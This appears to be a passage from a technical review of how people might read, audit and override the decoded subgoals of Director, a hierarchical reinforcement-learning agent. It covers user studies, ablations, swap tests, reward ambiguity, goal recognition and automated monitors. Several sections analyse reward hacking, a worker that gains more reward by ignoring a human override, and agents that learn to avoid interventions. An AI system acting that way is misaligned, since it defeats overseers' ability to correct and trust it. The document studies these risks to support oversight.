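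In *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals*, Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) described a robot arm's subgoals with yes-or-no statements instead of pictures, such as whether one block is above another or whether the gripper is holding a block. A conventional planning program, rather than a learned manager, produced a sequence of subgoals such as "pick up the red block" and "put it in the bin". A person could read the plan, add a step or change the order. The arm completed between 90% and 100% of attempts on each of eight tasks. These subgoals are readable because people chose the vocabulary beforehand, work that Director is meant to avoid. Neither team tested whether its system helped anyone understand the robot, and Prakash and colleagues left human-subject studies to future work.

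### Auditing and intervention

Hafner and colleagues suggest using decoded goals for audits and interventions, but they caution that Director "does not attempt to directly address such safety issues".

Auditing looks most promising when the decoded goals show places. If an ant ends up in the wrong corner of the maze, a record of its decoded goals could help an investigator tell whether the manager picked the wrong wall or the worker failed to reach the right one. Camera images alone would not distinguish these failures.

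Decoded goals would help much less when they show a score. Hafner and colleagues say that more powerful hierarchical systems will have to address reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. If a worker found a bug that raised its score in Pong, the decoded goal would look the same as if it had won the points fairly.

Intervention has to happen while the agent is running. The ant's manager issues about six subgoals a second, too fast for a person to examine each one. A person might have time to react if the goals stayed on the same wrong wall for several seconds, but not if a single bad goal was enough to cause harm. An automated observer could examine every goal, but someone would first have to define a bad goal.

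### Tests of human understanding

Both uses depend on people reading the pictures correctly. Hafner and colleagues did not test this, and their paper's checklist marks the questions about human subjects as not applicable. A search of preprints found no experiment in which people used decoded latent goals, from Director or any other agent, to predict behaviour or spot a wrong aim. User studies are also uncommon in the wider research on explaining reinforcement learning agents. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers in that field, of which only 16 included a user study.

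Gyevnar and Towers (2025) describe several ways to run such a test in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. People could predict an agent's next action, pick its overall goal from a list, or predict its next subgoal. Predicting the next action would make little sense for the ant, whose actions are joint torques. Predicting subgoals suits the purpose better, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" subgoal and suggest that researchers may have to label subgoals by hand.

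Director removes part of this difficulty because it records the exact vector the manager sent. Someone would still have to translate the vector into an answer such as "the purple wall". Researchers could avoid the translation by asking people to predict where the ant will be five seconds later and checking the predictions. They would need a second group that saw only the camera image, since people can often guess where a robot is going without any explanation.

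Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's overall goal. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with one of four aims: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to pick the aim from the four. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
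|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent's behaviour from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The video is the explanation most like a decoded goal, since it shows a possible future, and it worked best, but people who saw it were still wrong almost half the time. People also felt they understood the description of the next action nearly as well as the video, although the description barely helped them. When they said they were very confident after reading it, they were right only 21% of the time. A viewer's sense that Director's goals are meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the viewer has understood them.

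The results for expected rewards are relevant to goals that show only a score. About half the time, people identified the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three aims, they did little better than chance. They could not tell what an agent was trying to do just from knowing that it expected something good to happen.

Seeing a plan carried out can help people notice some errors. In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) asked 93 people to predict whether a robot's plan would succeed. Participants saw either a simulation of the robot following the plan or a 3D map of the scene made of dots. The simulation improved accuracy by up to 18% for plans that broke a basic rule, such as a one-armed robot trying to open a fridge while holding a mug. But it could also display an error message for these plans, which made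 the answer much easier. The improvement was not statistically significant for plans that ran to the end and might produce the wrong result, which are a better comparison for spotting a wrong goal.

The evidence for subgoals in words is more encouraging. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) had 105 people play a cooking game, most of them with advice from a computer assistant. Some participants saw only a recommended action, such as "Chop the tomato", while others also saw its subgoal, as in "Chop the tomato for the salad meal". A third version listed the other steps or meals that the action would make possible. For some participants, Das and colleagues corrupted about 15% of the recommendations. People who saw the subgoal avoided more of the bad advice, though the difference was significant in only one of the two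 games, and they followed good advice about as often as the other groups. In a later game without the assistant, people who had seen subgoals delivered meals with less delay than those who had received bare recommendations from the unreliable assistant.

Each group had only 15 people, and the errors suited this kind of explanation. Das and colleagues created them by replacing the right action with one for a different, later meal, so people may often have been able to spot the mistake from the meal's name. The researchers had also defined the subgoals in advance and written them as short phrases. Someone viewing Director's goals would first have to work out that a picture of a brown wall means "step onto the object in front of it".

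## Changing the goal channel to learn what it carries

When the ant walks towards the purple wall and its decoded goal shows a purple wall, the subgoal may be steering the worker, or the worker may be navigating from the latent state alone. Changing the goal channel can help determine which is happening.

Hafner and colleagues changed Director's goal channel in several ways, training a new agent for each change and comparing its scores with those of the standard agent. These ablations show what Director needs to learn successfully, but they are only indirect evidence about what a trained worker would do if someone replaced its subgoal.

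### Letting the manager write all 1,024 numbers

Without the goal autoencoder, Director failed in environments with sparser rewards but worked surprisingly well in some others, even though its decoded goals were uninterpretable. A high score is therefore no evidence that an agent's decoded goals are interpretable.

A subgoal can steer the worker even if it matches no state in the maze. Suppose one corridor leads to the latent state (1, 0) and another to (0, 1), and the manager sends (2, −5). No state resembles that vector, so the image decoder can't turn it into a sensible picture. But under the max-cosine reward, the worker earns about 0.07 in the first corridor and −0.17 in the second, so it has reason to take the first. The subgoal only has to rank the states within reach, and countless vectors produce the same ranking.

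Standard Director's goals probably look like places and postures because both of its decoders learned from the agent's own experience. But Hafner and colleagues added the autoencoder to make the manager's choice easier, and readable goals were a by-product. A designer who made that choice easier in another way could lose the readable goals without any drop in the score.

It is less clear why the ablated agent failed when rewards were sparse. The autoencoder's error also supplies the manager's novelty bonus, and Hafner and colleagues don't say whether the ablated agent kept that bonus. If it didn't, some failures may have come from poor exploration rather than the difficulty of choosing 1,024 numbers.

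Experiments with hand-made goals also suggest that what helps a manager differs from what helps a human reader. Dwiel and colleagues found that their robot arm stopped learning when they added a useless zero to its goals, a change that would hardly trouble a reader. They also rotated the goal space by 45 degrees, so that each of two coordinates became a mixture of both. This makes the numbers harder to read at a glance, but the two-level agent learned just as quickly.

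### Rewards that favour overshooting

The four worker rewards that Hafner and colleagues compared differ in how they treat overshooting. With the subgoal (3, 4), the state that matches it and a state twice as long earn these rewards:

| Worker's reward | State (3, 4) | State (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product, g · s | 25 | 50 |
| Inner product divided by ‖g‖² | 1 | 2 |
| Max-cosine (standard Director) | 1 | 0.5 |
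| Negative distance | 0 | −5 |

Under the first two rewards, the worker earns more by overshooting the subgoal than by reaching it. Agents trained with these rewards still performed well across tasks, so Director's success doesn't seem to depend on the worker trying to reach the exact state in the picture.

Negative distance, the one reward that did substantially worse, penalises every departure from that state. If Hafner and colleagues are right that it did worse because it doesn't let subgoals switch off dimensions, the agent benefits from subgoals that the worker can partly ignore. But a person looking at the picture would prefer a worker that tries to match all of it.

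In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) built an agent with a similar world model. They tried decoding both the subgoal and the current state into observations and rewarding the worker for making these match, instead of comparing the latent vectors directly. This led to slightly faster learning in simpler environments. They suspect that latent vectors are hard to compare because the world model has more dimensions than it needs, so similar situations can end up far apart.

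Such a reward would help someone reading the goals, because the worker would earn it for matching what the picture shows. A hidden component such as velocity would matter only if it affected the decoded observation. But nobody has reported making this change in Director, and Schiewer and colleagues' agent did not outscore conventional methods.

### A worker that also earns task reward

Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Director whose worker also earns task reward, with a weight of 1.0 on goal returns and 0.5 on task returns. They wanted the worker to fill in details that the manager's subgoals are too coarse to specify. On standard benchmarks, this version closed the remaining gap to the single-level DreamerV2. Across 55 Atari games, its median score relative to human players was higher than DreamerV2's.

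The standard version is better evidence than the mixed version that the goal channel works. Its worker never earns task reward, yet the agent learned a wide range of tasks, so the subgoals must have carried information about the task during training. The mixed version could succeed even if its worker ignored the manager, since DreamerV2 succeeds without one. Hafner and colleagues similarly argue that giving the worker task reward in the 2017 feudal network of Vezhnevets and colleagues calls the benefit of its manager into question.

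Task reward also gives the worker a reason to resist an override. Suppose a person sends the ant to the brown wall, away from the reward object, and the two kinds of return are on a similar scale. Walking to the brown wall earns a goal return of 0.6 and no task return. Walking to the reward object earns a goal return of 0.3, because the scenes are somewhat alike, and a task return of 1. The totals are:

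- Brown wall: 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.6
- Reward object: 1.0 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8

The worker earns more reward by disobeying. In general, it has a reason to disobey whenever half of the task return it would gain exceeds the goal return it would lose. This conflict should be less common under the agent's own manager, which earns most of its reward from the same task. A person's override may therefore be the first time the worker receives a subgoal that conflicts with the task reward, and good training scores are weak evidence of whether it will obey.

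Vezhnevets and colleagues designed their network so that the subgoal multiplies the worker's scores for its actions, to keep the worker from ignoring its manager. They add up the most recent subgoals and pass the sum through a linear layer with no constant term, so the layer can't replace the subgoal with a fixed signal. This guarantees that subgoals have some influence, but the worker doesn't have to move towards them. If the manager sends nearly the same vector all the time, the worker can still choose its actions mostly from its view of the game. Because the network adds up recent subgoals, replacing just one of them changes only part of the signal.

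A worker that gets no task reward may still have reasons to ignore a subgoal. Schiewer and colleagues found that a worker penalized for its distance from the subgoal may head for a state that ends the episode, because that stops the penalties. With positive rewards, their worker avoided such states, even when one of them was its subgoal. They recommend hiding the real end of the episode from the worker during training. Director's ant didn't have this problem, because its episodes end only when time runs out.

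### Gains that came from exploration

Evidence from before Director suggested that a hierarchy can be useful for reasons other than the information in its subgoals. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied HIRO on four tasks in which a simulated ant walks through a maze or pushes blocks. HIRO solved tasks on which ordinary single-level agents made almost no progress. To find out why, they trained a single-level "shadow" agent alongside it, with no manager or subgoals. 30% of the shadow agent's training data came from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own.

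The shadow agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, as long as it learned from rewards added up over several steps. It didn't need to learn using subgoals once HIRO had found the useful parts of the environment.

Nachum and colleagues then replaced the hierarchy with single-level agents. In a method called Explore & Exploit, one agent learned the task and another learned to reach randomly generated goals. The two agents took turns controlling the robot while it gathered data. A second method switched among five agents that were all learning the task. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. They concluded that hierarchy helped on these tasks mostly by improving exploration, and that keeping up one behaviour for several steps at a time mattered.

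The random goals in Explore & Exploit helped the agent explore, although no manager had chosen them and they expressed no plan. A hierarchy's advantage over a single-level agent therefore doesn't show that reading its subgoals would reveal a plan.

Nachum and colleagues tested only a few kinds of hierarchy and used x and y coordinates as goals, so their results may not carry over to Director. Director's exploration ablation partly fits the pattern. Hafner and colleagues gave the novelty bonus to the manager, the worker, both or neither. In the ant maze, the agent learned successfully only if the manager received the bonus, and giving it to the worker as well made the leg movements too chaotic. In standard benchmarks, which mostly need little long-term planning, the bonus wasn't necessary.

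But exploration alone doesn't explain Director's success in the mazes. Plan2Explore, a single-level agent with its own novelty bonus, failed to solve any of them reliably. Hafner and colleagues leave the question of why Director performs well to future work. Training a shadow agent on Director's experience would be one way to find out how much the manager contributes after exploration is over.

### Workers that receive codes

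In HIEROS, the lower levels receive the compressed code instead of the expanded subgoal that Director's worker gets. Mattes and colleagues report that this generally improved subgoal completion and rewards, but in their comparison on individual games, codes helped in Krull and Breakout and did much worse in Freeway.

When the worker takes codes, as in HIEROS, a person has fewer ways to write a bad subgoal. The person can still view the subgoal as a picture, because HIEROS expands the code to calculate the worker's reward. But a code's meaning can change during training, and HIEROS's worker lacks the protection against this that Director's worker has. Until the worker adapts, it would pursue the code's old meaning while the picture shows the new one.

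HIEROS also shows how task reward can weaken the channel. At its lower levels, task reward counts for more than subgoal reward and is also given as an input. Mattes and colleagues conclude that in Krull, where task rewards are frequent, the lowest level follows its subgoals loosely, "more like a hint". In Breakout, where task rewards are rare, it follows them more closely, but this doesn't improve its score. A one-level version of HIEROS, which has no subgoals, did significantly better at Breakout.

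If that is right, an override would be weakest where the worker receives task reward most often. The evidence is thin, though, because Mattes and colleagues base their interpretation on how much of each kind of reward the lowest level received. A worker can receive little subgoal reward because it ignores its subgoals or because they are hard to reach.

### Changing the horizon after training

Sharma and colleagues came closer to a direct test with their Director-based agent, whose manager chooses among several horizons and an unrestricted option. They trained the agent normally, then replaced only the choice of horizon. In one condition, they picked the horizon at random each time. In others, they used the same horizon throughout. These are the average scores over 100 runs for five tasks:

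| Task | Manager's choice | Random choice | Unrestricted only | 8 steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 967 | 961 | 952 | 953 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 900 | 855 | 842 | 298 |
| Cheetah, running | 861 | 729 | 846 | 544 |
| Hopper, hopping | 497 | 394 | 401 | 165 |
| Cart-pole, swinging up | 825 | 517 | 573 | 231 |

The choice of horizon hardly mattered for walking but mattered a lot for swinging up a pole on a cart. The walking result has at least two explanations. The worker may walk in much the same way whatever subgoal it receives, or the manager may propose similar subgoals at every horizon. The scores are consistent with both. All the substitute subgoals came from the trained manager and suited the robot's current state, so the experiment doesn't show what the worker would do with subgoals from another source.

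The cheetah results suggest that varied subgoals can help during training even if the agent doesn't need them afterwards. The trained agent still scored nearly twice as high as Director when it was limited to unrestricted subgoals, the only kind Director trains with. The manager and worker may both have learned better from a mixture of near and distant subgoals.

The horizon chosen in this design shows roughly how far ahead a subgoal is, which one of Director's pictures doesn't. The worker also earns reward only for approaching subgoals, yet on the cheetah task the agent came within about 6% of DreamerV3's score in the main comparison. At least on some tasks, better subgoals can recover much of the lost performance without giving the worker task reward, which would create an incentive to resist an override. A person writing a subgoal would have to choose a horizon as well as a code.

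### Shuffling, freezing and swapping subgoals

A more direct test would leave a trained agent's networks alone and change only the vector in the goal channel. Researchers could do this in several ways:

- **Freeze:** keep sending one subgoal after the manager would have replaced it.
- **Shuffle:** send the manager's own subgoals in a random order, so the worker receives familiar vectors at the wrong moments.
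- **Swap:** start two runs from the same state and send the purple wall in one and the brown wall in the other.

They would then compare where the ant went. They would also need pairs of runs with the same subgoal, because the worker's partly random actions make every run different.

This test matters because a message can carry information without affecting the agent that receives it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which a message is related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which the message changes what the receiver does. In the paper's experiments, pairs of AI agents learned to play simple games with a channel for messages. In some cases, an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent, so someone who read only the messages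 would have thought the agents were communicating.

Director's decoded goals are mostly evidence of signalling. They show that the manager's output is related to the situation, but the worker could be getting the same information from the latent state. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication, which involves changing the message while holding the situation fixed. Applied to a worker in state s with possible subgoals g₁, g₂ and so on, it is

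I(s) = Σ_j Σ_a p(g_j) wkr(a | s, g_j) log₂ [wkr(a | s, g_j) / p(a | s)]

Here p(g_j) is the probability of subgoal g_j, and p(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, averaged over the subgoals. Suppose there are two equally likely subgoals and two actions, left and right. If the worker always goes left under one subgoal and right under the other, the influence is 1 bit. If it goes left 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other, the influence is about 0.53 bits. If it goes left 90% of the time under both, the influence is zero.

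Holding the state fixed is essential because "go to the brown wall" might mean turning left at one junction and right at another. In an average over the whole maze, the subgoal could appear unrelated to turning even if the worker always followed it. For the ant, comparing whole stretches of movement would also make sense, since a difference in one joint torque may have no lasting effect.

A large influence doesn't prove that the worker moves toward its subgoals. A worker that turned right whenever the subgoal was on the left would also score 1 bit. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the ant ended up closer to the new subgoal than to the old one. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of robot learning, similarly recommends for current robots measuring success separately at each level, to distinguish bad plans from bad execution, and tracking the age of each subgoal to catch outdated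 guidance.

The agent's score would be a poor substitute for these measurements. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of communication between agents, warns that removing a channel and looking for a drop in reward doesn't adequately show what the channel contributes. The result also depends on what else the agent can see. When the robot policy in *Let It Be Simple* (2026) ran without its written instructions, its success rate fell to 8.8% on a set of tasks that share identical scenes, but didn't collapse on the other sets, where the robot had other clues to the task.

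The ant maze has the same problem because the reward object never moves. If the manager always sends the same subgoal at a given junction, the worker can learn the correct turn from the junction alone and still earn its full reward for approaching the subgoal. Unless the worker receives different subgoals in similar situations, rewarding it only for following them does not encourage it to use them. A convincing swap test would therefore include places where the ant's usual route and the new subgoal lead in different directions.

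A search of preprints found no study that systematically shuffled or swapped the subgoals of a trained Director agent, or of another agent with latent subgoals, and measured how the worker's actions changed. Vezhnevets and colleagues ran a freeze test in Seaquest, holding one subgoal fixed for an episode, but did not measure the subgoal's influence numerically.

In *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, 2019), the worker receives several subgoals at once, such as a direction to move in and a part of the screen to change, and earns both task reward and subgoal reward. When Xing added a random subgoal during training, the agent scored lower but still performed satisfactorily. That subgoal was random from the start, so the worker could learn how much attention to give it. A worker that had learned to rely on its manager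 might react very differently to the same random signal.

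## What a subgoal reveals about the manager's objective

If a swap test showed that the ant always heads for the subgoal in its goal channel, someone viewing the decoded goals would know where the ant is about to go, but not why its manager picked that place. The subgoal specifies only the worker's current target, whereas the objective has shaped the manager's weights and its critics' value estimates.

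Director's designers know the objective because they wrote its formula, which combines task reward with a novelty bonus. They can also query the reward predictor to see which latent states it associates with task reward. But a trained manager may pursue something else in unfamiliar situations, and someone who receives a finished agent may not have the formula. The critics' estimates are also ambiguous, because a high value for the purple wall could mean that the wall is the destination or that it is on the way to one.

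### Many objectives fit the same subgoals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. It applies to a manager if we treat subgoals as the manager's actions and the worker as part of its environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) showed that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every choice optimal. They suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour most clearly beats the alternatives, but this is only a rule of thumb for choosing among rewards that all fit the behaviour.

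Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. One is potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and Φ can give each state any number. Suppose R₁ rewards only touching the reward object, and Φ is 5 at the purple wall and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, R₂ adds 4.95 when the ant arrives at the wall and subtracts 5 when it leaves. If it leaves on the next step, discounting reduces the 5 to 4.95 and the two cancel. The best policy is the same under R₁ and R₂, even though R₂ appears to reward reaching purple walls. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even rich data on behaviour can't resolve this ambiguity, so more observations of the same maze wouldn't help.

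Potential shaping is a fairly harmless ambiguity because it preserves the best policies in every environment, but other ambiguities matter more. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's behaviour puts almost no constraint on the reward in places it never visits, except that the reward there can't be high enough to make a visit worthwhile. If the manager never sends the ant down a side corridor, its objective might assign that corridor a small reward, a large penalty or nothing. The difference might not show until something blocks the main route.

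Retraining the worker could also expose a difference between objectives that the manager's subgoals had hidden. Suppose a clumsy worker given a certain subgoal ends up in the left and right corridors equally often. One objective gives 1 for either corridor, and another gives 2 for the left and 0 for the right. Both average 1, so the manager has equal reason to send the subgoal under either. If the retrained worker always ends up in the right corridor, the subgoal is worth 1 under the first objective and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward inferred in one environment can be almost arbitrary wherever a new environment responds differently to the same actions.

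If two objectives lead the manager to send the same subgoals, even a perfect image decoder can't distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from ambiguous data inherits its ambiguity, and a decoded goal is computed from the subgoal.

So far, we have assumed that the manager is good at pursuing its objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes behaviour as the result of a reward R and a planner p, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Whenever (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), an agent with the opposite reward and the opposite way of planning. An ant that walks to the reward object might be trying to reach it and planning well, or trying to avoid it and planning as badly as possible.

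Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward, and that these assumptions can't be derived from behaviour.

An observer of Director has more to go on than someone inferring human preferences. Training pushes the manager towards higher returns, so perfect incompetence is a poor explanation for its choices. But the manager can still make ordinary mistakes. If it sends the ant to the wrong wall, it may have a different aim or may just have planned badly.

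Observing a reliably competent manager in several mazes can narrow down its possible objectives. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that if the observed environments differ enough, an inferred reward will carry over to a new environment, even if the observer can't fully identify the true reward.

### What an observer learns at a fork

Subgoals can still be evidence about an objective when the observer has specific possibilities in mind. Suppose manager A is heading for the reward object and manager B is heading for a power cable that the ant could damage. Both routes begin at the purple wall. An observer who starts at 50/50 can update with Bayes' rule, where g is the subgoal:

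P(A | g) = P(g | A)P(A) / [P(g | A)P(A) + P(g | B)P(B)]

If each manager sends the purple wall as a subgoal with probability 0.9, the probability of each manager is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), or 50%. The observer has read the subgoal correctly but learned nothing about which manager sent it, and seeing the same subgoal a hundred more times wouldn't help.

Where the routes divide, manager A sends the brown wall as the subgoal with probability 0.8, and manager B sends it with probability 0.1. When the brown wall appears, the probability that the manager is A rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%.

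That figure assumes that the observer reads the picture correctly. If they confuse "brown wall" with "not brown wall" 20% of the time, they will read it as brown with probability 0.68 under A and 0.26 under B, and their belief in A rises only to about 72%. Seeing the brown wall again 0.16 seconds later adds little, because a manager in nearly the same situation tends to repeat its subgoal. An observer who read both pictures correctly but treated them as independent would wrongly become more than 98% confident in A.

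The observer's starting belief also matters. Suppose only 1% of managers are like B, and a picture of the cable appears with probability 0.8 under B and 0.1 under A. After seeing the picture, the observer should give B a probability of only about 7.5%. That may be enough to justify stopping the ant if the damage would be serious, but most such alarms would be false.

These percentages compare only A and B. If a third manager had a different final aim but sent the same subgoals as A, observing those subgoals would not change how likely it is relative to A.

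### How late the fork can come

Goal recognition researchers measure this delay by worst-case distinctiveness, which *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) defines as the maximum number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. If A and B share a route for 20 seconds, the ant's manager can issue 125 subgoals before any of them distinguishes A from B. If the cable is two seconds past the fork, the observer then has about 12 subgoals in which to notice and act.

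A subgoal is more informative when fewer candidate goals share it. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) weights each landmark, a fact that must come true on the way to a goal, by the inverse of the number of candidate goals that share it. The purple wall gets a weight of 1/2 because two goals share it, and the brown wall gets 1 because it belongs to only one. An observer should therefore pay more attention to the first brown wall than to a long run of purple ones.

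People can also change the environment so that plans for different goals diverge sooner. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) treats this as a design problem of shortening the longest opening sequence shared by plans for two different goals. In the maze, a barrier that forces the ant to choose a side at the start would do this.

Reading subgoals may give an earlier warning than watching the ant, because Director's manager often picks distant targets. The decoded goal could show the brown wall while the ant is still walking along the shared corridor. That advantage shrinks if the manager uses nearby waypoints, and it disappears if the two objectives differ only in situations that never arise during testing.

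### Recognising harm without knowing the objective

A monitor may not need to identify the manager's objective. If it can recognise "go to the power cable" as harmful, it can stop the ant whether the manager was exploring, planning badly or seeking the cable. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that ambiguity about an inferred reward is acceptable when every remaining candidate leads to the same outcome in the given application.

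Reading a subgoal to predict harm works best when the destination itself is harmful. It works less well when the worker could break something on the way to a harmless destination, since the subgoal doesn't specify the path. Harm can also depend on the order of subgoals. For example, sending a robot to a stove and then to the front door is fine unless it turned the stove on, but neither destination looks wrong by itself.

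A person might also want to predict what the manager will do in a new situation, before it issues any subgoal there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer can sometimes rule out decisions without knowing the agent's internal model of the world. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people observed it.

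Their example shows how this can fail. A medical AI chooses between two treatments after learning their effects exactly. Doctors then consider using it for patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. The AI's past behaviour shows only that its preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. This range includes zero, so the doctors can't rule out either treatment.

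In this example, the doctors know what the AI is maximising but can't predict its choice because they don't know what effects it predicts for each treatment. Knowing a manager's objective also wouldn't be enough to predict its subgoals. Director's observers have an advantage because they can run its world model to see the futures it predicts, though these predictions may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

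### Four ways to override the manager

A person who decides to intervene has several options, and they leave the manager with different amounts of influence.

| Override | What changes | Source of the next subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Single substitution | One subgoal | The manager |
| Continuous substitution | Every subgoal for a period | The person, until they stop |
| Veto filter | Only subgoals that fail a check | The manager, within limits |
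| Removal of the manager | Every subgoal from then on | A person or another program |

A **single substitution** is the easiest override to undo. Suppose the manager is sending the ant left to the brown wall, and a person substitutes the purple wall on the right. The worker turns right for eight steps, then the manager receives the new latent state and issues another subgoal. Its objective hasn't changed, so if the brown wall still has the higher expected return, it will probably send the ant left again. The substitution's effect then lasts only a fraction of a second, unless the detour tipped the ant over or took it somewhere from which a different route is better.

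Recovering from mistakes is part of what makes a manager useful. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a two-level robot policy whose higher level can replan after the lower level fails. Replanning raised the policy's success rate from 83.3% to 89.8% before further training and from 92.1% to 95.2% afterwards. Nobody overrode a goal in this experiment, but a manager that gets back on course after a worker's error could do the same after a person's correction.

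Continuous substitution prevents this for as long as it lasts. Software can repeat one vector every eight steps, so the person doesn't have to enter each subgoal by hand, but they take over the manager's job of choosing waypoints and reacting when the worker gets stuck. When they stop, the manager resumes from wherever the ant is.

That return of control can itself cause problems. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone flying among ten other aircraft, using a single-level policy with a memory of what it has observed. They ran matched pairs of flights, with and without overrides, and counted how often the interrupted flight failed when the uninterrupted one succeeded. This happened in about 30% of pairs with four half-second overrides, but in 48% with one two-second override.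 With three one-second overrides it happened in about 35%, even though they took more time in total than the single two-second one.

Part of the damage came from the drone's memory. When Conrad and colleagues put the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted flight, without changing the drone's position, the collision rate rose by 4.6%. Erasing the memory after an override also caused more collisions, because it removed useful information. Policies that received a signal about the override recovered better. In a small trial with one human operator, they lost 21% to 25% of otherwise successful flights, compared with about 65% for the standard policy.

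These overrides replaced steering commands, whereas an override in Director replaces a subgoal and the worker still chooses the movements. Director's latent state also carries memory, but that memory would include the worker's real actions, so the disruption might be smaller. The manager could still reach states it has rarely visited.

**A veto filter** passes the manager's subgoals to the worker unless they are forbidden. Rejecting a subgoal is simple, but the worker still needs a goal vector as input. Under the max-cosine reward, an all-zero vector would earn zero in every state, so the worker would have no reason to stop or to prefer one movement over another. The designers would need a tested fallback, such as a subgoal for standing still.

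They could also have the manager choose again whenever it picks a forbidden subgoal. Suppose it picks the brown wall 80% of the time, a spot beside the brown wall 15% of the time and the purple wall 5% of the time. If the brown wall is forbidden and the manager samples until it picks something permitted, it picks the spot beside the brown wall 75% of the time and the purple wall 25%. The ant usually ends up next to the forbidden target because the objective still determines which permitted subgoals the manager is most likely to pick.

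If the filter operates during training, the manager may adapt to it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some learning algorithms ignore such interventions, while others learn to avoid those that reduce reward.

Removing the manager stops it from influencing new subgoals, but the worker keeps the habits it learned under that manager. In the version of Director whose worker also earns task reward, the worker may keep pursuing the task too. The worker still runs without the manager, so something else must supply its subgoals. If the last subgoal vector stays in the worker's input, the worker will keep pursuing it.

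### 375 subgoals a minute

Each of the ant's subgoals lasts 8 steps, or 0.16 seconds at 50 steps per second. A one-minute episode of 3,000 steps therefore contains 375 subgoals, too many for a person to approve one by one.

*Diurnal Variation in Visual Simple Reaction Time between and within Genders* cites earlier measurements in which people took 231 to 397 milliseconds to respond to a simple visual signal. The manager would already have replaced the subgoal by the time someone pressed a button just to show that a picture had appeared.

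People need time to take control from an automated system. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of research on drivers taking over from automated cars, cites an analysis of 520 cases with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Driving is only a rough comparison, but the ant would go through 17 subgoals in 2.72 seconds. A person who spent that long on every decoded goal would need 17 minutes to review each minute of walking. This is feasible for auditing a failure, but not for live review.

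A live display could show a new picture only when the subgoal changes substantially. If the ant's manager keeps sending the purple wall as its subgoal for ten seconds, the viewer would see one picture instead of about 62. Viewers could catch a wrong aim that persists, but the display might hide a small change that matters.

An automated monitor could keep up, but it has to limit false alarms. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses a standard definition of when a monitor raises an alarm:

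T_δ = inf{t | s(τ_t) > δ}

τ_t is everything the monitor has observed up to time t, s is its score for how abnormal that looks, and δ is the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds the threshold. A lower threshold catches failures sooner but stops more runs that would have succeeded. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless subgoals, independently of one another, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 98% of episodes with 375 subgoals. To average one false alarm per hundred such episodes, it could wrongly flag only one subgoal in 37,500.

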